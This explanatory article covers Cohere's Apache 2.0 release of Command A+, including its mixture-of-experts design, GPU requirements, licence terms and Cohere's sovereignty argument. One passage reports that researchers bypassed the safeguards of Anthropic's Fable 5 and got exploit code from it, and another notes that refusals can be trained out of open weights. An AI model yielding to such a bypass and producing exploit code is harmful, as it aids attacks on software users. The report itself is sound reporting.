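# Cohere's release of Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence

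## What Cohere released in May 2026

Command A+ is a large language model that the Canadian company Cohere released on 20 May 2026. Cohere published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may download, run and alter them and build commercial products on them, with few conditions. People could already download the weights of earlier Command models, but commercial use required a separate agreement with Cohere. Command A+ was Cohere's strongest language model at its release, and the company's online model list still showed no newer Command model at the start of December 2026.

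### The company and its customers

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and governments. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, it earns its money from API access (a customer's software sends text to a model on Cohere's machines and gets text back) and from North, its workplace software for building and running AI agents. The same article gives Cohere's 2025 revenue as $240 million and its valuation in September 2025 as $7 billion.

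Royal Bank of Canada, Bell Canada, Fujitsu and PwC are among the 300 customers that Cohere reported by October 2026. Sacra, an investor-research site, estimates that about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments, in which the model runs in the customer's own data centre or in a walled-off part of a cloud that the customer controls. Outsiders cannot easily check this figure because Cohere is a private company, but it fits the buyers Cohere targets. In its press release for Command A+, Cohere (2026) addressed governments and regulated industries, and stressed that the model can run wherever sensitive data is kept, including on "air-gapped" machines with no connection to outside networks. Cohere calls this sovereign AI, meaning AI that an organisation or country runs and controls itself.

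On 16 September Cohere signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer of small language models for companies and public agencies. If regulators approve, the combined firm will have more than 1,000 staff and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. On 29 October Cohere (2026) announced the first close of a new funding round. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the round has a target of C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, and that its backers include Canada, Nvidia and the German retailer Schwarz Group. Cohere did not disclose how much it had secured.

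### Weights, open-weight releases and licences

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces roughly the length of a short word. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one of those tokens to the text, and repeats the process. The computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions that uses numbers set during training, called weights or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and some fairly standard software can run the model without asking its maker for anything.

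An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence permits. Many developers instead keep their weights private and sell access through an API. Customers then have to send their text outside their own systems, and they depend on the developer for the price, the reliability of the service and the model's continued availability. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control over its customers.

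Being able to download a model's weights does not mean being allowed to use them for every purpose. A permissive licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution with few conditions. Apache 2.0, one of the best-known examples, also grants patent rights. The release notes that open with Cohere's *Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter* include a later model, North Small Translate, with the same parameter counts and suggested numbers of processors as Command A+. Anyone can download its weights too, but only for non-commercial use.

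The terms also depend on where a person uses the model. In its documentation, Cohere distinguishes "open source deployment", where someone downloads Command A+ from Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, from use on Cohere's own services, where the customer's contract and Cohere's usage policy still apply.

Cohere calls Command A+ both "open-source" and "open-weight", the less contested term. Open source normally means that anyone may use, study, change and share a work for any purpose. People disagree about what this requires of an AI model, because the training data and training code shape the result as much as the weights do. Cohere's documentation describes the training data by category: publicly available information, datasets Cohere built itself (some of them synthetic), and datasets from specialised vendors.

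### One model in place of four

Before May 2026, Cohere's main line had four models. Command A was the general model, Command A Reasoning wrote out intermediate steps before answering, Command A Vision took images as well as text, and Command A Translate did machine translation. *Introducing Command A+* (2026), Cohere's launch post, presents the new model as a merger of all four, after a year of installing North for customers in which the company wanted one model that was simpler to deploy. The table combines figures from that post and Cohere's model list.

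| Model | Version | Parameters | Input | Languages | Context (tokens) | Longest output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | March 2025 | 111 billion | Text | 23 | 256,000 | 8,000 |
| Command A Vision | July 2025 | 112 billion | Text, images | 6 | 128,000 | 8,000 |
| Command A Reasoning | August 2025 | 111 billion | Text | 23 | 256,000 | 32,000 |
| Command A Translate | August 2025 | 111 billion | Text | 23 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
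| Command A+ | May 2026 | 218 billion (25 billion active) | Text, images | 48 | 128,000 | 64,000 |

A customer that wanted all four functions on its own machines previously needed room for 445 billion parameters, and now needs room for 218 billion. The 48 languages include every official language of the European Union. However, Command A+ can take in only 128,000 tokens of text at once (somewhat under 100,000 English words), which is half the context of Command A and Command A Reasoning. A firm that feeds very long contracts or case files to the older models might notice the lower limit.

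Cohere built Command A+ largely for agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over several steps using outside software. In one example from the model card, a user asks for a day's sales figures. The model produces a structured request to a sales database, receives the result and writes a summary. It can also cite the result each figure came from. Cohere reports large gains over Command A Reasoning on such tasks.

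Command A+ is also Cohere's first mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token. The earlier Command A models are dense, so every token passes through all 111 billion parameters. In Command A+, large parts of the network consist of 128 parallel blocks called "experts". A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through the eight with the highest scores. An additional shared expert handles every token. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, gives these numbers in the model card. The word "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns the blocks a subject and the division of labour emerges in training.

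Command A+ uses 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters to process each token, according to the launch post, the documentation and the model card. These are called the active parameters. In its press release, Cohere mistakenly wrote that there were 24 billion and that the model activates them "per prompt". The second error could mislead a buyer, because the router chooses experts afresh for every token. All but the shortest prompts will therefore use a great many of the experts, and all 218 billion parameters have to be ready in memory.

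A mixture-of-experts design therefore saves computation and time. Cohere measured Command A+ producing up to 63% more tokens per second than Command A Reasoning at the same numerical precision, with up to 17% less wait for the first token. The speedup is much smaller than the more than fourfold drop in active parameters, which is unsurprising because much of the time spent running a large model goes to moving data rather than arithmetic. Cohere also changed the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The same text now takes 20% fewer tokens in Arabic, 18% fewer in Japanese and 16% fewer in Korean. Because cost rises with the number of tokens, customers working in those languages save a little more.

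### How much memory the model needs

Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once, and the weights should fit in the GPUs' own memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights alone take up 436 gigabytes (GB) for 218 billion parameters. Cohere states its requirements in H100s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs whose common version has 80 GB of memory.

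Quantization brings the figure down by storing each number with fewer bits. It works like rounding prices to whole dollars, which makes a price list shorter and, for most purposes, nearly as good. Cohere published Command A+ in three formats, and the model card lists the minimum number of GPUs for each, for both the H100 and the newer, larger B200.

| Format | Memory for 218 billion parameters | Minimum H100s (combined memory) | Minimum B200s |
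|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 436 GB | 8 (640 GB) | 4 |
| 8-bit | 218 GB | 4 (320 GB) | 2 |
| 4-bit | about 109 GB | 2 (160 GB) | 1 |

Halving the number of bits per weight halves the hardware needed. In every row, the GPUs have more memory than the weights take up, because a running model also has to store intermediate results for all the text it is processing. These results take up more memory as the text gets longer and as more people use the model at the same time. Cohere limits this growth in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Three in every four of these layers relate a token only to those in a nearby stretch of text, while the fourth covers all the earlier text.

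The 109 GB in the last row is a lower bound. Cohere Labs stored only the experts at 4 bits and kept the attention layers at full precision. The published counts allow a rough estimate of the real size. Call the parameters in the 128 experts *E* and all the others *R*, both in billions. Together they make up the whole model, and each token uses all of *R* but only 8 of the 128 experts, which is one sixteenth of *E*:

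*E* + *R* = 218

*E*/16 + *R* = 25

Command A+ has an estimated 206 billion parameters in its experts and 12 billion elsewhere. The expert parameters take 103 GB at half a byte each, and the rest take 24 GB at two bytes each, for a total of about 127 GB. The scaling factors stored with the 4-bit weights raise the total somewhat, and it would be somewhat lower if Cohere also stored the shared expert at 4 bits. Either way, the model fits on two H100s but not on one.

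Rounding this coarse usually makes a model worse, especially a reasoning model, because small errors accumulate over its long chains of steps. To limit the damage, Cohere Labs trained the 4-bit version further, with the rounding already in place, to reproduce the full-precision model's probabilities for each next token. This let the weights adjust to the rounding. Cohere Labs describes the remaining differences in quality among the three formats as negligible and recommends the 4-bit version for most uses. Because the developer is judging its own model, a careful buyer would repeat the comparison on its own documents.

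Cohere had already stated the same two-GPU minimum for Command A. That model's 111 billion parameters take 222 GB at 16 bits, so its minimum must have relied on quantization too. Command A+ has roughly twice the parameters and combines the functions of four models, but can run on the same number of GPUs. Cohere ran its speed tests on a server with eight B200s, so a customer with the minimum of two H100s should not expect those speeds.

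### Who can use the permission

An ordinary office laptop has 16 or 32 GB of memory, a fraction of what even the 4-bit version of Command A+ needs, and H100s are data-centre equipment. A bank, a ministry or a university department can obtain two of them, but most individuals and many small firms lack the hardware to run the model themselves, even though the licence allows it. Cohere later published a model closer to what they can run, North Mini Code, also under Apache 2.0. This programming model has 30 billion parameters, so it needs 60 GB at 16 bits and could shrink to about 15 GB at 4 bits.

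People without GPUs can use Command A+ through hosted services. Cohere offers it free over its API up to a usage limit, and sells production use through Model Vault, a service that runs models on dedicated, isolated machines. Cohere also lists Command A+ as available on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Under Apache 2.0, any company with enough GPUs may host the model and charge for access without paying Cohere a share.

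The legal effect of the licence can be stated fairly exactly for an organisation that owns two H100s and could already download the older Command weights. It is harder to establish why Cohere gave up the power to charge such an organisation, because companies rarely publish all their reasons. It is harder still to tell whether the decision helped Cohere compete with the Chinese and American developers whose open-weight models the same organisation could download instead.

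## How Apache 2.0 differs from the licences on earlier Command models

A public licence lets anyone copy, change or share a work on stated terms without asking the owner first. Cohere released the earlier Command models under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence limited to non-commercial use, and added a policy that bans certain uses. It attached no such policy to the Command A+ weights.

### Cohere's licences up to May 2026

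The table covers the Command models and the models most closely related to them. Aya is Cohere Labs' family of multilingual models, and Cohere Transcribe turns speech into text.

| Model | Release | Licence on the weights | Added use policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | February 2024 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Command R | March 2024 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Yes |
| Command R+ | April 2024 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Yes |
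| Aya 23 | May 2024 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Yes |
| Command A | March 2025 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Yes |
| Command A Vision | July 2025 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Yes |
| Command A Reasoning | August 2025 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Yes |
| Command A Translate | August 2025 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Yes |
| Tiny Aya | February 2026 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Yes |
| Cohere Transcribe | March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Command A+ | May 2026 | Apache 2.0 | None |

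Cohere did not extend the Apache 2.0 licence to its earlier Command models. In August 2026, three months after the release of Command A+, Cohere Labs still offered Command A under CC BY-NC with the use policy. The terms for Command R, Command R+ and Command A Reasoning were also unchanged, as were those for Command A Vision as of July. A firm that wants Command A for its longer context therefore still needs an agreement with Cohere before using it commercially.

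Cohere could offer the older models on other terms whenever it liked, because CC BY-NC is non-exclusive and Section 6 of the licence allows this. It sold commercial permission separately, and on the card for Command A Reasoning, Cohere Labs directs commercial users to the sales team. The software developer Simon Willison called Command A "very much not open source" when it came out. Willison (2025) noted in *13th March 2025* that a business had to ask for a price or use the API.

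Cohere Labs also required users to fill in a form before downloading the older models, but not before downloading Command A+. For Command R+, users had to give their contact details and agree to receive emails about Cohere's products. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya-Expanse-32B* has the same form for that later model. For Command A Translate, Cohere Labs added a box in which users promised to use the model only for non-commercial purposes.

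### Whether Command A+ was Cohere's first Apache model

Cohere released Cohere Transcribe under Apache 2.0 on 26 March, about eight weeks before Command A+ (Cohere, 2026). Transcribe has only 2 billion parameters, but Cohere trained it from scratch, and Cohere Labs' *Cohere Transcribe* gives the licence as Apache 2.0 with no added terms. Aidan Gomez's description of Command A+ on X as "our first fully open source Apache 2 model", which VentureBeat repeated, is therefore wrong if taken literally. His co-founder Ivan Zhang pointed to Transcribe as the earlier model.

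Aya 101 is two years older. Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs) led the project, which involved more than 3,000 researchers in 119 countries. Willison (2024) recorded in *13th February 2024* that both the model and its training data had an Apache 2.0 licence. The model had this licence from the start, since the first version of the card that Cohere For AI uploaded contained only the Apache tag.

Command A+ was the first Command model under Apache 2.0, but Gomez's broader claim does not hold. He could answer that Aya 101 was not wholly Cohere's own work, since Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya 101* gives its architecture as that of mT5-xxl, a Google model that the Aya team trained further. Transcribe would still contradict his claim. The word "fully" does not make the claim correct either, because Aya 101 came with its training data and Command A+ did not.

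Cohere was choosing licences model by model in early 2026. On 17 February, it launched Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models small enough for everyday devices (Gülen, 2026, *Cohere launches Tiny Aya multilingual AI models for 70+ languages*). Cohere Labs released them under CC BY-NC with the use policy, five weeks before Transcribe came out under Apache 2.0. In May, Cohere extended the permissive licence to its strongest language model.

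### CC BY-NC 4.0 and the addendum

Cohere publishes its own copy of CC BY-NC 4.0, with the use policy attached as an addendum. Section 2 lets users copy and share the weights, and make and share modified versions ("Adapted Material"), for non-commercial purposes only. This grant is worldwide, free of charge and irrevocable.

Section 1 defines a use as non-commercial if it is "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The test applies to the use, whoever the user is, so a company's use of the weights can be non-commercial and a charity's commercial. A use can be commercial even if no money changes hands, because commercial advantage is enough. The word "primarily" makes some cases unclear. A university group that publishes its findings and receives some industry funding is probably making a non-commercial use. It is harder to classify the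 use by an engineer who tests Command A for a week to help an employer decide whether to buy a licence.

Courts have said little about such cases. In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), a US appeals court allowed a copy shop to charge for reproducing teaching materials under a related Creative Commons licence, because the shop was working for schools whose own use was non-commercial. By the same reasoning, a cloud company might be allowed to charge a university for running Command A. However, hosting a language model is very different from photocopying on request, and another court might well rule differently.

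People have to give credit only if they share the weights, modified or not, with the public. They must then keep the creator's name, the copyright notice, and the references to the licence and its disclaimer of warranties. They must also state whether they changed anything and include the licence or a link to it.

CC BY-NC does not license patents or trademarks. Unlike copyright, which covers a particular work, a patent covers a method regardless of who writes the code for it. If Cohere held a patent on a technique used in Command A, a researcher could comply with every term of CC BY-NC and still infringe the patent. Cohere may never have intended to sue anyone for this, but the licence contains no promise that it will not.

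The addendum makes all rights under the licence conditional on compliance with Cohere Labs' Acceptable Use Policy. The policy forbids violence, harassment, sexual exploitation, fraud, and collecting or inferring sensitive personal information without lawful authority. It also forbids generating synthetic data for commercial purposes. A user who breaks these rules breaches the licence and automatically loses their rights under it, but regains them if they fix the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

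The addendum cites the policy by its web address without specifying a version, and Cohere can edit that page. A court might hold users only to the version they accepted, but the text does not settle this, and a cautious lawyer would give little weight to the word "irrevocable" as long as Cohere can rewrite a condition of the grant.

### Apache 2.0

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, published version 2.0 of its licence in 2004. It wrote the licence for software. The "Work" is whatever the owner releases, here the model weights and accompanying files. Each "Contributor", roughly anyone who owns rights in part of the work, grants permission for that part. Cohere is the contributor for Command A+ as released.

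Section 2, the copyright grant, lets the user reproduce the work, prepare derivative works from it, display or perform it publicly, sublicense it and distribute it. The list follows the exclusive rights in the US Copyright Act, which makes it far less ambiguous than the one-sentence permission in the older BSD licence, according to *Licence Profile*, a law-journal commentary. The grant is perpetual, worldwide and free of charge, and it does not restrict the purpose of use. It also differs from CC BY-NC in allowing sublicensing. Under CC BY-NC, every new recipient must take a licence directly from Cohere.

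In Section 3 of Apache 2.0, Cohere licenses the patents it controls that a person would necessarily infringe by using Command A+ as Cohere released it. The grant does not cover other companies' patents, so an outsider with a patent on a mixture-of-experts technique could still sue a user. It also does not cover what users add. If a customer connected Command A+ to its own search system, and that system infringed a separate Cohere patent, the licence would offer no defence.

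Under Apache 2.0, a company loses its patent licence for Command A+ on the day it sues anyone for patent infringement by the model. For example, a chip company that sued a bank on those grounds would lose its patent licence but keep its copyright licence, and everyone else's rights would continue. Suing the same bank over an unrelated payments app would not affect either licence. The clause discourages companies that use the model from bringing patent suits against it.

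The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License* sets four conditions for passing on the work or a modified version of it:

- Recipients must get a copy of the licence.
- Modified files must carry a prominent notice of the change.
- The copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source form must stay in place, apart from any that no longer apply.
- If the original includes a text file called NOTICE, its attributions must travel with the copy.

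People who modify the work may license their changes on their own terms or keep them private. The licence defines "source form" as the form best suited to making modifications, which is hard to apply to a model. People usually modify a model by training its existing weights further, but a thorough revision would also require the training data and code.

Apache 2.0 gives no right to use Cohere's trademarks, except for customary use in describing where the work came from. Cohere supplies the weights without any warranty that they work, suit a given purpose or don't infringe anyone's rights, and it accepts almost no liability for damage. These terms are standard and resemble those of CC BY-NC. BananaIP's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2008), a law firm's summary, lists both limits alongside the rights granted. Section 9 of the licence lets anyone who redistributes the work sell their own warranty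 or support, provided they bear the risk themselves.

Both licences are irrevocable, but they differ in how a user can lose permission to use the model. Under CC BY-NC, any breach ends that permission, including a breach of the use policy. Apache 2.0 has no general termination clause. A company that ignores the redistribution conditions may infringe copyright in the copies it distributes, but Cohere cannot withdraw the licence just because it dislikes how a company uses the model.

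### Three users under the two licences

A bank that uses a model to search and summarise internal documents for its staff would probably not count as a non-commercial user under CC BY-NC, even if it shared no weights and charged nobody for the service. The tool saves working time, which is a commercial advantage. The bank would need a separate agreement to use Command A, but it could download the Command A+ weights and start without one. Because it would give no copies to anyone outside the bank, Apache 2.0's redistribution conditions would not apply, and it would not have to credit Cohere. It would, however, bear any loss if the assistant misread a loan contract.

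A consultancy might train the model further on legal documents and sell the result to law firms. Under CC BY-NC, the new weights would probably be Adapted Material, which may be shared only for non-commercial purposes. Selling them is clearly commercial, and giving them away to attract paying clients probably is too. Under Apache 2.0, the consultancy may charge what it likes. If it delivers the weights to a client, it must include the licence, mark the changed files and keep the notices. These conditions don't apply if it runs the model on its own servers and clients only send questions, because it distributes no copy. It may advertise the product as built on Command A+, but a name such as "Cohere Legal" would risk a trademark claim.

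The law is less clear when a rival developer generates millions of answers with the model and trains its own model on them, a practice called distillation. The copyright terms of CC BY-NC hardly cover this, because the answers are not the weights and are probably not an adaptation of them. The ban on commercial synthetic data does cover it, and Cohere Labs gives training and benchmarking as examples of forbidden uses. Those examples concern derivatives of Cohere's models and related products, and a rival could argue that a separately built model is neither. That argument looks weak, because the ban covers all commercial synthetic data and the examples only illustrate it. The ban would still not bind a company that found the answers online and had never accepted Cohere's terms.

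Apache 2.0 has no term about outputs, so a rival of Cohere may train on whatever Command A+ produces. VentureBeat listed the absence of non-compete clauses among the new licence's attractions. Cohere gives no warranty against infringement, so the rival bears the risk that some answers repeat another author's protected text.

### Whether copyright covers the weights

Both licences give permission under copyright, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all. US law requires original expression by a human author. An automatic procedure set the 218 billion numbers in Command A+ by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's prediction errors, and nobody at Cohere chose any of them. Supporters of protection could argue that people selected the training data, designed the network and decided which version to keep, much as a photographer composes a picture that the camera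 then records. But the engineers made those choices mostly to improve the model's performance, and copyright does not protect a method of getting good results.

The European Union has a separate database right based on investment, not creativity, and CC BY-NC covers it explicitly. It is doubtful that weights qualify, because a database legally consists of independent items and a single weight means nothing on its own. Only makers based in Europe can hold the right, which would probably exclude Cohere, a Canadian company.

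If no such right exists, CC BY-NC restricts much less than it appears to. Creative Commons explains in its notice to users that its licences do not regulate uses that need no permission. Cohere could still rely on contract law against people who accepted its terms in the download form, but a contract binds only those who agree to it, and others can get the weights from republished copies. In April 2024, a Hugging Face user called jartine published a repackaged copy of Command R+. A packager of Aya 23 on Hugging Face included Cohere's licence with the addendum, but a person who downloads such a copy may never have filled in Cohere's form or promised Cohere anything.

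The uncertainty about whether copyright covers model weights poses little risk to users of Command A+. Apache 2.0 gives them permission if copyright applies, and if it doesn't, they need no such permission and still have the patent licence. But nobody can say exactly how much legal power Cohere gave up in May 2026, because it may never have had some of that power.

### What Cohere gave up

Under Apache 2.0, Cohere can no longer make a company pay before using Command A+ commercially, and without the form it does not learn who has downloaded the weights. Cohere can stop distributing the weights or choose stricter terms for another model, as it did for North Small Translate in September (Cohere, 2026), but anyone who already has Command A+ can keep using it under Apache 2.0 and pass it on.

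Cohere also gave up control over how people use the downloaded weights. Its Usage Policy, last updated in November 2024, still binds customers of its hosted service. The policy bans eleven categories of activity, including weapons production, predictive policing, political propaganda and attacks on computer systems. A business that builds a public chatbot on the service must disclose that users are dealing with an AI system.

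If the bank uses Cohere's service, it may run the document assistant, because the policy expressly exempts back-office work such as summarising documents from its rules on high-risk activities. It may not let the model decide automatically who gets a loan. That contractual ban does not apply if the bank runs the downloaded weights itself, though it must still comply with lending, data-protection and other laws.

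Cohere's documentation distinguishes its own services from the Hugging Face download, which suggests that the policy does not cover the downloaded weights. A cautious reader might still think it does, because its opening sentence extends it to all Cohere products and services, "including Cohere models". However, someone who accepts only Apache 2.0 has not agreed to the policy.

Critics could object that this allows misuse, since a company could now build predictive-policing software on Command A+ without breaking any promise to Cohere. Cohere had helped establish the idea that developers should set rules against misuse when it wrote a set of best practices in 2022 with two other developers, OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) cites the document as part of an emerging norm among developers of closed models.

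Cohere can suspend an account on its own service, but it cannot suspend a copy of a model on someone else's server. It would rarely know about misuse there, since it cannot see even the inputs of paying customers who run its models in their own environments. To enforce the old terms, it would have to hear of the abuse from someone else, identify the user and sue, perhaps in another country, over weights that copyright may not protect. A fraudster who already ignores criminal law will not obey a licence. The old terms also could not preserve the model's trained refusals, because anyone with the weights can train them away.

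The reply is convincing for criminals but less convincing for companies with lawyers. An established supplier of police software has good reason to avoid a model whose terms forbid its business, since a customer or investor may check. Written terms also give Hugging Face or a cloud provider a reason to take down a harmful modified version when Cohere complains. Cohere's old policy did not mention predictive policing, but Cohere could have banned it in the terms for Command A+. By choosing plain Apache 2.0, Cohere gave up that influence over firms that would probably have obeyed.

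## Cohere's stated reason: customers should control the models they rely on

Cohere's founders present the release as giving up power that no supplier should hold over its customers. On the day of the release, Nick Frosst wrote on X that AI could go "one of two ways": it could disempower most people, as he thinks the internet and mobile phones did because a few companies came to dominate them, or it could empower the people who use it. In a video, he added that AI will empower people only if they own it, "and that only happens if things are open-sourced", according to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*.

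### The argument from control

On a panel at a Canadian government conference before the licence change, Frosst said that when people say "sovereignty", he mentally substitutes "autonomy" or "agency" (Canada School of Public Service, *GC Data Conference 2026 Fireside Chat*, 2026). He applies the idea to people, companies and countries. A week after the release, he told a Toronto audience that AI should run privately on its users' machines, where "it can't be shut off by whoever made the model" (CEOInterviews, *Nick Frosst on AI*). In Cohere's press release, he said that organisations should "own their intelligence layer instead of renting it".

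Gomez (2026) made the fullest case in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, an essay for *Fortune* published during the G7 summit in June. He compares renting AI to relying on a single source of energy, and complains that suppliers often use "sovereignty" as a marketing label. He proposes testing a customer's independence by asking whether the customer can adapt the model and decide when to update it, whether the data stays on domestic machines that no outside company can reach, and whether the customer could move the system elsewhere and keep it running if an outside service closed.

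The argument for the new licence has three premises:

1. A customer that depends on a supplier for a model takes a risk, because the supplier can withdraw the model, change it or raise the price, and a government can order the supplier to cut the customer off.
2. A customer that runs the weights on its own machines escapes that risk.
3. A non-commercial licence brings the risk back for a business, because the supplier can refuse commercial permission or charge more for it.

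If all three premises are true, a developer that wants its customers to be in control should let them use the weights commercially without asking permission. Frosst and Gomez mostly discuss the first two, which applied equally to Command A under its old terms. Only the third concerns the change of licence, and Cohere touches on it in the press release by promising "no licensing restrictions".

### How Cohere made the decision

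In a post on X, Gomez credited Frosst with championing Apache 2.0 and called the change "not an obvious decision". *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (McLauchlan, 2026) also names Frosst as a main champion of Cohere's open releases. Little else about the decision is public, including who needed persuading. A colleague could reasonably have objected that the release would irrevocably give Cohere's strongest language model to competitors as well as customers.

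On BetaKit's podcast, Frosst said he wanted to release open weights to empower users and to get the models to consumers, whom Cohere otherwise hardly serves. He also had a commercial reason. A week after the release, *Cohere bets open sourcing AI models will help drive growth* (Hemmadi, 2026) quoted him as confident that free use would bring Cohere more business. The argument from control may still be sincere, but Cohere sells control, so its principles and its commercial interests both favour open release. Its public statements cannot show which mattered more.

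### The US ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models

Just over three weeks after Cohere released Command A+, the US government gave the company's founders an example of the risk they had described. On Tuesday 9 June the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

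At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter after the administration failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

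The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller system that screens requests, to block the reported technique.

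The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls ended 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the models. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

DW reported that the American "kill switch" had stunned experts and allies. BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* quoted Gomez calling the ban on foreign access a "massive wake-up call". BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* reported that Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, described a "huge number" of enquiries from businesses and governments in the days that followed. Those enquiries may not lead to purchases, and Pineau was speaking for the company that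 would make the sales.

In a podcast recorded before the ban, Frosst warned about relying on a country that shuts off access every now and again, saying "that's not a foundation you can build on" (BetaKit, *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*).

The ban is good evidence for the first premise. A company in Toronto or Berlin lost a working product overnight because of a dispute it had no part in, between an American developer and the US government. The damage was probably modest, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days and customers could fall back on older Claude models. But another ban could affect a model that a hospital or a bank has used for a year.

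The ban is much weaker evidence for Apache 2.0, because a bank running Command A in its own data centre under a paid contract would have been as safe from this kind of order as one running the free Command A+ weights. A government could also stop new downloads by acting against Cohere or Hugging Face. Copies already on customers' machines would keep working, so a customer that wants this protection would need to store its own copy.

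### Jensen Huang's open letter

On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies among the signatories at that point, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft steered the letter. He thought it was meant to prevent American limits on open weights, and that worrying about such limits was reasonable after the Fable 5 ban.

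The full text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes much the same case for control as Cohere does. It argues that organisations do not want to be locked into one provider, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It adds that open weights lower costs, increase competition and help defenders against cyberattacks, but concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories ask policymakers to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation, which Cohere had already allowed for Command A+ by dropping its ban on commercial synthetic data.

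That Saturday, Cohere announced it had signed. The list of signatories had passed 50 names, and Cohere was the only company on it headquartered in Canada. Frosst wrote that unless users control AI, it is "just another piece of tech oligarchy control". By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed.

Cohere's signature on the letter is weak evidence of its motives. Signing required no sacrifice, and OpenAI and Google also signed, although they keep their strongest models closed. Nvidia sells the chips on which customers would run open weights. The letter is also a plea for American leadership, which is an odd cause for a company that markets itself as an alternative to American suppliers.

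The signatories do not mention licences either. They define open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure, and the old Command A fits that definition despite its non-commercial terms. They hope businesses will build on such models, which requires permission for commercial use, but they do not state this requirement.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. In its reply, Anthropic denied seeking a ban on open-weight models and called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that defenders would always benefit as much as attackers. A model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, he wrote, while a defence could take years. The argument for customer control concerns only the risks to the customer, so it does not address this danger.

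Frosst argues that the organisation deploying a model should decide what the model may do. In *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026), he says that models "should do what they're told in the preamble", meaning the standing instructions a deployer gives a model before anyone uses it. A private business might block hacking functions that a national security agency needs to test its own systems. He dismisses much of the talk of existential risk as unrealistic. His position fits Cohere's decision to attach no use policy to Command A+, but it offers no protection against a deployer who wants to do harm.

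### What a customer with the weights still needs

BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026) quotes Gomez as saying at Davos that Cohere had "no external dependencies other than chips". Chips are a large exception for customers outside the United States, since Cohere states the hardware requirements for Command A+ in Nvidia GPUs. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China hold 90% of the world's computing power. A bank that owns its GPUs can keep using them if Nvidia stops selling to its country, but a bank that rents them from an American cloud company could lose its model as abruptly as Anthropic's customers did, whatever the licence on the weights.

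Gomez accepts that most countries will never own every layer of the AI stack, and wants democracies to share capacity through alliances. Frosst compares AI with electricity. Ontario gets about 55% of its power from nuclear plants that depend on foreign parts and expertise, but people in Ontario decide whether the power stays on. The comparison is fair for hardware that a customer owns, because a plant operator or a bank with its own GPUs has some time to find another supplier if deliveries stop. A customer can lose access to a hosted model in an evening.

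A customer with the weights can refuse an update, which meets Gomez's condition about the model, but has no right to receive one. Command A+ will become outdated over time unless someone gives it newer documents or trains it further, because it has no information about events after its training. Cohere may also release the model's successor on stricter terms.

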